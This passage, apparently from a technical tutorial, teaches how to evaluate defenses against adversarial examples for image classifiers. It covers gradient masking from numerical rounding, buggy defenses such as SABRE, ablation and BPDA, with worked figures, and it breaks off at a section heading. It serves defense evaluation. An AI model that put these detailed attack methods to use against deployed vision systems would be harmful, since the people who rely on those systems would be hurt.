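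Rounding can reduce a sigmoid's gradient to zero. The sigmoid is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its slope is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. At $z = 20$, both $e^{-20}$ and the true slope are about $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$. That would be enough for PGD under an $L_\infty$ budget, which uses only the gradient's sign. But a standard 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, so $1 + e^{-20}$ is rounded to 1. The computed sigmoid is then exactly 1, its slope is $1 \times (1-1) = 0$, and the attack doesn't change the input.

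Large negative values cause a different problem. At $z = -110$ the sigmoid is about $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$, which is smaller than any positive 32-bit number, so the computer stores 0. At 0, the logarithm is minus infinity and has an infinite slope. The backward pass multiplies this infinite slope by the sigmoid's slope of zero and returns "not a number". If the attacker removes the sigmoid and differentiates $z$ itself, the slope is 1 in both cases.

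Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm that merged the outputs, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin-type loss. Accuracy at 0.031 fell below 20%. They made these changes together, so their result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

They then attacked each of the nine wrong classes separately, repeated every attack from five random starting points, and kept any successful image found during a run, not just the last one. At 100 steps per run, this takes up to 4,500 steps per image. Accuracy fell below 5%. Most of the drop from 57% had come from repairing the gradients and the loss, and the extra computation accounted for the rest.

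Gradients can vanish in a similar way without any defense, as they did for the overconfident classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, which decide whether a voter has filled in a ballot bubble. For one image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so their exponentials were about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ and $8.0 \times 10^{-22}$. The second is so much smaller that adding it to the first changes nothing, and the computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the correct answer, here $[1, 0] - [1, 0]$, which is zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

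In one test, the gradient was zero at PGD's first step on all 1,000 bubble images used to attack a ResNet-20, a common type of image network. Random starting points did not reliably fix this, because the gradient could become zero again later. Using the difference between the two logits as the loss did fix it, because the slope of that loss with respect to each logit is always 1 or −1. An attacker who finds zero gradients in a defended model should therefore check whether the undefended base model has them too before attributing them to the defense.

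### Four versions of SABRE

SABRE, a 2024 defense, filters each input and then passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted their paper. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke the original code and three later revisions, making only a very small change each time.

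The paper already contained warning signs. SABRE reportedly kept 92.66% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under twenty PGD steps. The paper's comparison also listed adversarial training at about 30% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, when the established figure was over 90%. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the paper, directed it to particular passages or figures, and asked for one cause for concern. It identified the first two problems, and he confirmed them himself.

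| Version | Why PGD failed | Carlini's change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | BPDA replaced a usable gradient with the identity | Remove the BPDA wrapper | 0% robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| First revision | A rounding function had a negative slope | Add a BPDA wrapper around the rounding | 21% attack success on MNIST, 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| Late May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Leave out the rounding during the attack | 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
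| 4 June 2024 | PGD steps raised accuracy, for reasons Carlini didn't establish | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

The first bug was in the attack, which used BPDA to substitute a stand-in for SABRE's filter when computing gradients. The filter was already differentiable, as its designers had stressed, so no stand-in was needed. The designers later explained that they had used BPDA to ensure differentiability regardless of implementation details, but doing so replaced the true gradient with a much worse one.

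The designers accepted that this break worked and added a step that rounds pixel values. They told Carlini that the step had always been part of SABRE and that the paper had left it out as unimportant. They had written their own rounding function so that it would have a nonzero gradient. For a scaled pixel value $x$, the code computes

$$x - \big[(1+c)\,x - \lfloor x \rfloor\big] + s = \lfloor x \rfloor - c\,x + s$$

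where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ is $x$ rounded down, $c$ is a small constant, and $s$ is 0 or 1 depending on whether $x$ should be rounded up. Between jumps only the middle term varies, so the slope is $-c$. By the chain rule, this reverses the sign of the gradient for every pixel, and PGD moves away from the adversarial examples at full speed, however small $c$ is.

An attacker can catch such an error by comparing the program's gradient with the change in output between two inputs. Suppose $c = 0.01$ and the function rounds to one decimal place. It maps 0.32 to 0.2968 and 0.52 to 0.4948, so the average slope between these points is $0.198/0.2 = 0.99$, but the program's gradient is −0.01. To check a whole defense in the same way, the attacker moves the input slightly forwards and backwards along one random direction and compares the change in the loss with the change calculated from the gradient.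 This needs only two evaluations of the loss, but the attacker should repeat it with several distances in case the defense rounds its values.

Carlini's second attack succeeded on 21% of MNIST images because the revised defense turned every pixel black or white, which on its own removes most small perturbations. To check that nothing else in SABRE was responsible, he changed the rounding to one decimal place, and the attack succeeded every time. A 2017 paper had reported 13% attack success against black-and-white conversion alone, so the rest of SABRE appeared to make the defense less robust than that conversion by itself.

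The designers had not supplied a CIFAR-10 model, so Carlini had trained one with their code. When he told them about the second attack, they replied that their fix was incomplete for CIFAR-10, which needed a different adjustment. In late May they released a model and about 300 lines of changes, and he broke it the same day. The June version removed all rounding, although the designers had earlier told him that rounding was necessary. They now said that this version matched the original experiments. When Carlini ran their own PGD evaluation on it, accuracy rose to 100%, but the paper had reported 93%.

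Most of this history comes from Carlini, who was attacking the defense, but he prints the code changes, which are short enough for others to check. He also prints the designers' reply to an early draft. They argued that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model, and they had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input. They accepted the theoretical limit at 0.5 but said an attack was not guaranteed to find the necessary perturbations. This is true, but robust accuracy depends on whether those perturbations exist, so high accuracy at 0.5 can only mean that the attack missed them.

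### Gradient errors in diffusion-based purification

Faulty gradients have also distorted evaluations of diffusion-based purification, a family of defenses. These defenses add noise to an image and then clean it before classification with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a well-known version from 2022, takes dozens of steps to clean an image, and ordinary backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results from every step in memory.

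DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which calculates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing every step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), by Lee and Kim, points out that the gradient then depends on how well a numerical solver performs. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers judged the adjoint-based attack flawed.

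Replacing the diffusion model with the identity on the backward pass, as BPDA often does, isn't a good alternative. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave them nearly unchanged, so the identity is a fair approximation. Diffusion models make larger, structured changes that the identity gradient doesn't match.

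Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem without approximating the gradient. The program stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when it needs them, which takes longer. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients computed this way and found that DiffPure and another purifier, GDMP, were less robust than their designers had claimed.

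In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) still found incorrect gradients in evaluations of these defenses. They also criticize evaluators for testing only one random purification of each adversarial example. *DiffBreak* reports that the defense collapses under a test that accounts for an attacker's ability to resubmit an image several times. Gradient errors therefore explain only part of the overestimate. *ADBM* makes a similar point about an earlier attack that used checkpointing to get the full gradient but ran too few steps or averaged over too few random draws.

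The two-point gradient check also works here, as long as both evaluations use the same random noise. Otherwise, differences in the noise can hide the effect of moving the input.

### Errors that favor the attacker

Bugs in an attack can also make a defense look weaker than it is. Zhang et al. (2024) reported reducing the accuracy of a defense called a multi-resolution self-ensemble to near zero. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their perturbations far exceeded the stated budget of 8/255.

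The attack's PGD function correctly kept each round's output within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But the attack used up to twenty rounds, and each round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. When Fort reran the code, the largest pixel change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After twenty, it could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake.

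With the budget enforced, Fort, who helped design the defense, measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. He tested a considerably stronger model than the one his critics had attacked, so his figure doesn't show what their attack would have achieved without the bug, but it does cast doubt on the near-zero result. Separate code that checked the largest change between each final image and its original would have caught the error before publication.

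### Refuting the idea or only the implementation

Whether a break counts against the idea behind a defense depends partly on where the error was. Correcting an error in the attack leaves the defense unchanged. In Carlini's first break of SABRE, for example, the defense had never been as robust as its designers reported, and the corrected attack measured its robustness properly.

A successful attack is less conclusive when the defense has a bug, because a corrected version might do better. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector with the missing sign operator would probably have been more effective had the operator been included. Their attack broke the detector that the designers had released and tested, but it doesn't show how a corrected one would perform.

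A defense's underlying idea can survive a bug in its code if something else supports it, such as a mathematical argument. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in an existing certifier, a program meant to prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes a label. The program miscalculated the Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a network's output can change with its input. For an ordinary, non-robust MNIST model, it reported 98.42% verified robust accuracy, yet attacks within the certified budget succeeded on 8,682 test images that it had declared robust. These certificates couldn't be trusted, but the bug didn't affect the mathematical argument, which a correct program could still use.

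SABRE and the error-correcting codes defense had no such proof. The main evidence for their robustness was that certain attacks had failed, and once an error explains those failures, that evidence is gone. Either idea might still work in another form. Tramèr and colleagues say they don't consider the techniques they broke worthless, but they expect anyone who claims a new version is robust to support that claim with a strong adaptive evaluation.

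A repaired defense needs a new evaluation. Attackers should record which version of the code they broke. When the repair is obvious, they can make it themselves and attack the corrected version, which gives better evidence about the idea behind the defense than breaking code with a known bug.

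## Finding the component that carries the robustness

When the code runs correctly and a simple attack still fails, the attacker needs to know which part of the defense is responsible. The usual method is ablation, which means removing, fixing or isolating one component at a time and measuring how robust accuracy changes. A component may make the model harder to fool, or it may only make adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. Distinguishing these usually requires a further test on the full defense.

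### The ablation procedure

| Test | Informative result | What to try next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack the base model without the defense | Accuracy falls to near 0% | Run the resulting images on the full defense |
| Attack each component alone | One component fails easily, and its failure is enough to change the answer | Leave the other components out of the loss |
| Remove one component at a time | The attack starts to work when one component is missing | Run the resulting images on the full defense |
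| Fix the randomness | The attack starts to work | Average the gradient over more random draws |
| Compare how much each scoring term varies between classes | One term accounts for most of the gap | Attack only that term |

The base model is a good place to start because standard attacks usually work on it, and its robust accuracy can be compared with the full defense's. If the base model resists attack, the full defense may well keep some accuracy too. Tramèr and colleagues found that ME-Net's base classifier was moderately robust, so they didn't expect to push the full defense's accuracy much below their best result.

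Removing a component can give an ambiguous result, as happened with "ensemble everything everywhere", the multi-resolution defense that Fort helped design. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes class scores from several layers of one network, and combines them with CrossMax. This operation subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and returns the third-highest result for each class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) replaced CrossMax with a plain average, and PGD then worked reliably. Either CrossMax had made the model robust, or it had only masked the gradients that PGD relies on.

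To decide between these possibilities, they tested the original defense on the images that PGD had made against the averaging model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.6%, compared with 54.0% when PGD attacked the original directly, so CrossMax had been masking gradients. Averaging over random draws lowered accuracy to 27.5%. More steps, more draws and a different loss then lowered it to 11.3%, whereas AutoAttack had left it at 61.8%. These figures come from the corrected version of the evaluation and cover only 100 test images. If the images had failed to fool the original defense, the attacker would have learned less, because CrossMax might have provided real robustness or the averaging model might have been too different from the original.

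Fixing the randomness means giving the defense the same random draws on every run. If an attack still fails with the draws fixed, randomness isn't the main obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they saw many sharp spikes with the full defense, and fixing the draws removed most of them. This suggested averaging over draws as the next step.

The last test is to measure how much each term in the classifier's score differs between classes. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a term that adds the same amount to every class can't change the answer, however large it is. Suppose a digit classifier adds two terms, which are −40.2 and −0.1 for the class "3" and −40.5 and −9.0 for the class "8". The totals are −40.3 and −49.5, so "3" wins by 9.2. The first term is far larger in size but contributes only 0.3 to that gap, while the second contributes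 8.9. An attacker should repeat the test on perturbed images, because a term that hardly differs between classes on clean images may differ a lot under attack.

Ablation also works on ensembles. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) studies an ensemble defense that transforms its inputs. It compares types of transformation in controlled experiments and concludes that the ensemble doesn't provide the expected robustness.

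### The generative classifier, part by part

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) proposed the generative classifier that Tramèr's group reduced to pseudocode. A generative classifier learns what inputs from each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a given input, whereas an ordinary classifier directly learns which label fits. If adversarial examples lie far from all natural inputs, as some researchers had conjectured, a generative classifier should give them low probabilities, which would make them easier to resist or reject.

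Li and colleagues compared several versions, and the one they found most robust, GBZ, assumes that a hidden random vector $\eta$ produces both the image $x$ and the label $y$:

$$p(x, y, \eta) = p(\eta)\, p(y \mid \eta)\, p(x \mid \eta)$$

The earlier pseudocode, where $\eta$ appears as `v`, implements this with an encoder and two decoders. Each sample's score has four terms. One penalizes poor reconstruction of the image, and another, the label cross-entropy $L_{CE}$, penalizes a decoded label that differs from the candidate class. The other two compare how likely $\eta$ is in general with how likely the encoder was to produce it.

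Generative models of raw pixels did badly on CIFAR-10, where two of the versions classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. So for the full ten-class task, Li and colleagues used features from an intermediate layer of VGG16, an ordinary pretrained image network, as the classifier's input.

Li and colleagues also added detectors. For each class, the best-performing detector stores $\bar p$, the average vector of class probabilities over the training images. It rejects an input with probability vector $p$ if the KL divergence $\sum_i \bar p_i \log(\bar p_i / p_i)$, computed with the predicted class's $\bar p$, exceeds a threshold. The divergence is high when the classifier is much more or much less confident than usual. They chose the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on training data.

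Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking in several ways. On MNIST with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, white-box PGD left 29.7% accuracy, and a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the logits left 79.0%. They concluded that gradient masking was unlikely because the attack using exact gradients worked better. They also attacked the classifier and the detector together, which lowered detection but raised accuracy, and concluded that the attack couldn't defeat both.

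In another of their comparisons, on MNIST, PGD left GBZ at 30.8% accuracy, but a similar attack with momentum left it at 5.0%. Momentum carries part of each gradient over to later steps, so it partly averages over the random draws, which may explain the difference. Random draws would also add noise to the gradients that a black-box attack estimates from the logits. If the same randomness interferes with both attacks, the black-box attack doing worse than the white-box one is poor evidence against gradient masking.

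Tramèr and colleagues first tried more PGD steps and more random samples, but neither helped. They then tried random perturbations with many restarts, and after a few thousand trials accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. The drop came from randomness in the model rather than from the perturbations. With ten samples of $\eta$, the model's scores varied so much that it misclassified even an unchanged test image 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting the same image 14 times is more likely than not to produce at least one wrong answer. Designers could fix this by drawing more samples, but classification would take longer.

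To find an attack that didn't depend on luck, Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms for the true class with those for other classes. Only the label cross-entropy, $L_{CE}$, differed much. This is plausible because, in the formula for GBZ, the class appears directly only in $p(y \mid \eta)$ and affects the other terms only through the $\eta$ that the encoder produces.

They ran standard PGD to maximize $L_{CE}$ for the true class. To stabilize the gradient, they used 100 samples of $\eta$ when generating the adversarial examples, then tested them on the original defense with 10 samples. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, at budgets of 0.3 and 8/255 respectively. They did not try to evade the detector, but it still caught only 20% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. These figures imply that the attack defeated the whole system on roughly 75% of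 MNIST images and 85% of CIFAR-10 images.

The first attack on the detector, the failed minimization mentioned earlier, was slow because the KL divergence depends on every class's score. Tramèr and colleagues next made the label decoder's output match its output on a clean image from another class, which fooled the classifier and detector together 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. They then noticed that everything after VGG16 depends only on its features, so they matched those features to the ones from a clean image of another class. This attack succeeded every time. The ablation of the scoring terms had not revealed this weakness because it compared only parts of the generative classifier, not the undefended network in front of it.

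On MNIST, where the defense has no VGG16 stage, each adversarial example still failed about 10% of the time. The model also misclassified clean images at about that rate, so the failures didn't necessarily mean that some robustness remained. Tramèr and colleagues fixed the seed for the samples of $\eta$, which didn't affect the model's accuracy. PGD on $L_{CE}$, stopping as soon as an image fooled the classifier and passed the detector, then succeeded every time, so the remaining failures came from the variation in the scores. They left open whether some MNIST examples could fool the model on nearly every random draw.

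### Comparison with the base model

Many defenses add something to a model that is already robust, so high accuracy for the combination is weak evidence that the addition helps. Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on each input at test time (*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, 2022). Some alter the input before classification, and others alter the model's parameters or internal values. For each defense, the researchers also attacked the static base model, the same classifier without that procedure.

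The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the budget is 2/255. It also gives each defense's running time as a multiple of the base model's.

| Defense | What it does at test time | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Base model | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SODEF | Solves a differential equation starting from the features | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
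| HD | Alters the input to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AID-purifier | Alters the input until a second network rates it as cleaner | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | Alters the input using a loss that compares augmented images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-Adversaries | Alters the input to raise confidence in the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
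| Closed-loop control | Adjusts the internal values at each layer | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| SOAP | Alters the input until two augmented copies give similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step to make the input look cleaner to a second network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| ADP | Adds noise and removes it with a learned denoiser | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

None of the five defenses with a robust base model improved on it, and four scored lower. Most of these losses are small. For SODEF, the difference was 17 images out of 1,000. HD lost two points on one base model, but it scored the same as a second and 0.2 points above a third. There is therefore better evidence that these defenses don't help than that they do harm, except perhaps for AID-purifier, which lost 5.5 points. Contrastive purification was tested with a batch size of 50 instead of 512, which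 may have weakened it.

The other four began with base models that had little or no robustness. Croce and colleagues call the improvements minor, which fits three of them. ADP gained 33.7 points, but it remained well below adversarial training and took 176 times as long to run as its base model. The attack on ADP used only ten gradient steps, so a longer attack might reduce that gain.

Several designers found that their defense improved on its base model when they tested it on images made by attacking the base model, usually with AutoAttack. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or when the model already misclassifies that image. Most attacks on a robust base model fail, so most of the images used to test the defense were clean. SODEF's accuracy in this test was 60.9%, compared with 53.9% for the base model. When Croce and colleagues kept the image with the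 highest loss from each run, even if it hadn't fooled the base model, SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%. An image that narrowly fails to fool the base model may be close enough to a decision boundary for the defense's own changes to push it across.

For Anti-Adversaries, the result follows almost entirely from the design. The defense changes the input to make the base model more confident in its prediction, so apart from rare numerical effects it can't change the label, and any input that fools the base model also fools the defended one. Croce and colleagues confirmed this with RayS, an attack that isn't affected by confidence because it uses only the predicted label. Under RayS, the base and defended models both had 66.6% accuracy. Adversarial images made using the base model's gradients reduced both to 63.7%.

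The base model also needs to be tested with a strong attack. ATLD+'s base model scored 65.4% against a 100-step C&W attack but only 7.7% against a stronger version of PGD. If the attackers had stopped at the first figure, they would have greatly overestimated the base model's robustness when comparing it with the defense. One clue that the first figure was too high was that adversarial images made on the base model transferred to the defense less well than images made on a different, adversarially trained network.

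The base model can also be too weak to make a useful comparison. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, AID-purifier raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% at a perturbation size of 12/255, and a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. The purifier still improved on its base model, but Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training alone.

### Comparison with adversarial training alone

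A defense that adds a component to adversarial training should be compared with the same network using adversarial training alone, at the same budget and against an equally strong attack. In Mixup Inference, the strongest base model already used a form of adversarial training and had 42.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The designers reported 63.4% for the full defense against an attacker unaware of it, and roughly 57% against their adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing step in their attack and measured 43.9%, which reduced the apparent gain over the base model from about 15 points to 1.4.

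Mixup Inference runs only at test time in this comparison, so the base model is easy to recover. If a component is also used in training, removing it afterwards isn't enough, because it has already affected the examples the network learned from. If it weakened the training attack, those examples were too easy. This is probably why k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net each did worse when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training does alone.

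A defense's training objective can also have a gap. Asymmetrical adversarial training, a defense from 2020, uses one detector per class, and its generative version picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Each detector learns to give low scores to perturbed images from other classes, but it trains only on clean images from its own class, so nothing in training keeps the true class's score high under attack. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the generative version's robust accuracy from 55% to 37% at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. They suggest that also training each detector on adversarial examples from its own class might make the defense more robust.

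A full comparison needs four models: the plain network, the network with only the component, the network with only adversarial training, and the network with both. If the designers released only the combined model, the attacker can train the one with only adversarial training or look up a published result for the same architecture and budget. When the combined model does worse than adversarial training alone, the first thing to examine is the attack used in training.

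### Returning to the full defense

An attack on a simplified defense is evidence about the real one only if the same images fool both. They often did for CrossMax, but they didn't in one case of diffusion-based purification.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed all the random noise in a purifier and used the same draws to make and test their attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT when the draws were fresh. They regard 23.7% as the defense's real robustness and attribute the additional accuracy with fresh draws to gradient masking caused by randomness. However, when they made adversarial examples with one fixed set of draws and tested them with another, accuracy was 77.4%, so the attack barely worked on different noise.

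Under the usual white-box threat model, an attacker can't predict future draws. The fixed-seed result therefore shows that randomness stops the attack, but not that any single perturbation would fool most draws. Testing that requires attacking the random defense. According to Liu and Wei, two earlier evaluations of DiffPure did this with better gradients and measured about 46% robust accuracy, compared with the original claim of 70.64%. Liu and Wei's own 23.7% is useful for diagnosis but shouldn't replace estimates from attacks on the random defense. The generative classifier was a simpler case because the attack already worked about 90% of the time with fresh draws, so the fixed seed was needed only to explain the remaining failures.

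Components can also interact, so that each is easy to defeat alone but harder to defeat in combination. The detector in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* has two checks. One rejects an input if random noise changes the model's output too much. Earlier attackers had defeated a similar check with high-confidence adversarial examples, which noise hardly affects. The other rejects inputs that take too many attack steps to misclassify, which would catch those high-confidence examples. Attacking either check alone would therefore make the detector look weaker than it is.

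Removing one component at a time has a similar weakness. If two components each block gradients, the attack still fails after the attacker removes either one, so neither appears to matter. Adding components to the base model one by one avoids this problem, because the attack stops working as soon as the attacker adds the first blocking component.

When gradients can pass through the whole defense, Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking all of it. This is usually a better first attack than targeting a single component because the attacker doesn't have to guess which parts matter. ADP's original evaluation replaced the purification step with the identity when computing gradients, although every operation in that step was differentiable. Croce and colleagues used the real gradient, averaged over 200 random draws, and accuracy fell from the claimed 69.7% to 33.7%. They also attacked the whole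 of ATLD+, which adds a single differentiable step.

Targeting one part of a defense makes sense when the full gradient exists but doesn't help the attack, as with CrossMax, or when one term largely determines the output, as in the generative classifier. It can also save time, although using a faster version of a slow component is often better than leaving it out. HD takes 20 steps to alter each input, so Croce and colleagues made adversarial examples against a 5-step version and tested them on the full one. Accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 65.9% for examples made on the base model without HD.

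## Building a version of the defense that gradients can pass through

Once ablation has shown which component blocks the gradients, the attacker has five ways around it:

1. Rewrite the component in an automatic-differentiation library, which records each operation and computes the gradient from the record.
2. Leave out a step that doesn't affect the decision.
3. Replace the component with a smooth approximation.
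4. Use BPDA, with a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass only.
5. Change variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the component.

It makes sense to try these methods in roughly this order. Rewriting keeps the exact gradient, but each of the others relies on an assumption the attacker has to check. A change of variables comes last because it suits only a few defenses.

### Rewriting or removing a step

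The Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, a defense from 2018, preprocesses an image by expressing it as a sum of cosine waves, keeping the largest coefficients, converting the result back into an image and repeating this several times. Its designers showed that adversarial examples made against the classifier alone stopped working after this preprocessing. Tramèr and colleagues found that all of the preprocessing was already differentiable, so they only had to rewrite it as differentiable code and put it in front of the classifier. They then ran an existing $L_0$ attack on the combination without further changes. The attack needed to alter a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model, so the defense added no measurable robustness.

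Keeping only the largest coefficients is a linear operation with an ordinary gradient as long as the selection stays the same, although a small change in the image can alter which ones are kept. k-Winners-Take-All also keeps only the largest values, but it does so in every layer, and changes of less than 0.1% to the input make its loss jump. Its gradients are correct only within tiny regions, and rewriting the code would not make them more useful.

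An attacker can remove any step that never changes the predicted class, such as rounding the logits extremely finely or the logarithm in the error-correcting codes defense. The attacker usually has to keep preprocessing, because it is meant to change the classifier's input.

### Smooth and cheaper substitutes

If a component affects the decision but has no usable gradient, the attacker can build a second model with a differentiable substitute, attack that model, and run the resulting images on the real defense. This is a transfer attack. Tramèr's group notes that transfer attacks are often weak but can be strong when the two models are nearly identical.

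A substitute can also help when the real component is differentiable but its gradients take too much compute. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* crafts adversarial images against DDIM, a diffusion purifier light enough to differentiate in full, and then uses them against other purifiers. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, these images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against the other purifiers, which included simple filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models. All of these systems used the same classifier, so the attacked model and the target differed only in the purifier. The choice of substitute matters, because images made with weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers.

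### Deriving BPDA

Athalye and colleagues began with defenses of the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ cleans the image and $f$ is an ordinary classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla_u L(f(u))\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of $g$'s partial derivatives. The second factor is easy to compute because $f$ is an ordinary network. The first causes the trouble, since for an operation such as rounding it is zero almost everywhere.

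A preprocessor should leave a normal image looking much as it did, so $g(x) \approx x$. The identity function has the identity matrix as its derivative, and putting that in place of $J_g(x)$ gives

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u))\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to update the uncleaned one. If the defense cleans images by rounding, this gradient approximates the average slope over distances longer than one rounding step. That is more useful than the true gradient, which is zero, because the attacker moves in steps of finite size.

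The general method works for any layer and any differentiable stand-in that behaves similarly. It takes one line of code:

```
output = standin(x) + stop_gradient(component(x) - standin(x))
```

The two stand-in terms cancel, so the output equals that of the real component. But `stop_gradient` makes the library treat the bracket as a constant, so the gradient comes only from the first term.

Athalye's group used the identity stand-in against JPEG compression and against a defense that reduces the number of brightness levels. Two other transformations from the same 2018 defense paper involved randomness, so the attack on them combined BPDA with averaging over random draws, as later attacks on ME-Net did. The designers had reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for their strongest defenses, but the new attacks reduced accuracy to 0% and made the model output the attacker's chosen wrong class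 every time. BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong.

### An example with rounding

Suppose a defense rounds a single pixel $x$ to one decimal place, giving $r(x)$, and the classifier's margin loss is $4r(x) - 2.1$. The attack succeeds when the loss is above zero. The pixel starts at 0.52, and the attack may change it by up to 0.05 in either direction.

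The true gradient is zero, so ordinary PGD leaves the pixel at 0.52. With the identity as the stand-in, the gradient is 4. PGD uses only its sign, so with a step size of 0.02 the pixel moves as follows:

| Step | $x$ | $r(x)$ | Loss of the real defense | Loss without rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

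The first step has no effect on the classifier. The loss rises only when the pixel crosses the boundary at 0.55, so an attack that stops as soon as the loss fails to improve would end one step too early. With a budget of 0.02, the pixel could not reach the boundary, so no attack on this pixel could succeed.

A real image has thousands of pixels, and some are always near a boundary. If the pixel values are spread evenly, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets about 31% of the pixels cross the next boundary in the direction the attacker wants. Rounding then changes each of those pixels by 0.1, so the average change is 0.031, the same as without the defense. This may be why coarse rounding protects so little on photographs. It works better on MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or white and few are near the boundary between the two.

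### Why the real component stays in the forward pass

The last column of the table shows what happens if the attacker leaves out the rounding in both the forward and backward passes. The loss turns positive after one step, so an attack that stops at the first success would return 0.54, which the real defense still classifies correctly. A deep network adds a second problem, because its gradient varies from point to point and the attacker would compute it at $x$ instead of at $r(x)$, the input the classifier receives.

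Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

PixelDefend, from 2018, uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. The paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. It dismissed attacks on the whole system, arguing that gradients would vanish over the long computation and that calculating them would take a lot of computing power. BPDA, which avoids differentiating that computation, reduced accuracy to 9%. Using the identity as the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes amounts to attacking the undefended classifier. That version failed, probably because it produces the kind of images PixelDefend was built to clean.

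For thermometer encoding, the identity won't do, because the encoding turns one number into several. With $l$ levels, the $k$-th digit of the code is 1 if the pixel value exceeds $k/l$ and 0 otherwise. The attackers used the stand-in

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

For a pixel of 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each value up produces the real code, 1111110000. (The paper's formula rounds down, which doesn't reproduce its own example.) The stand-in is crude because it has zero slope at the seventh digit, the next to switch on if the pixel became brighter. Yet an attack using it reduced accuracy to 1% on the version without adversarial training, at a budget of 0.015, half the budget in the designers' claim.

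A simpler test had already suggested a problem with the adversarially trained version. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack only reduced it to 80%.

### Changing variables

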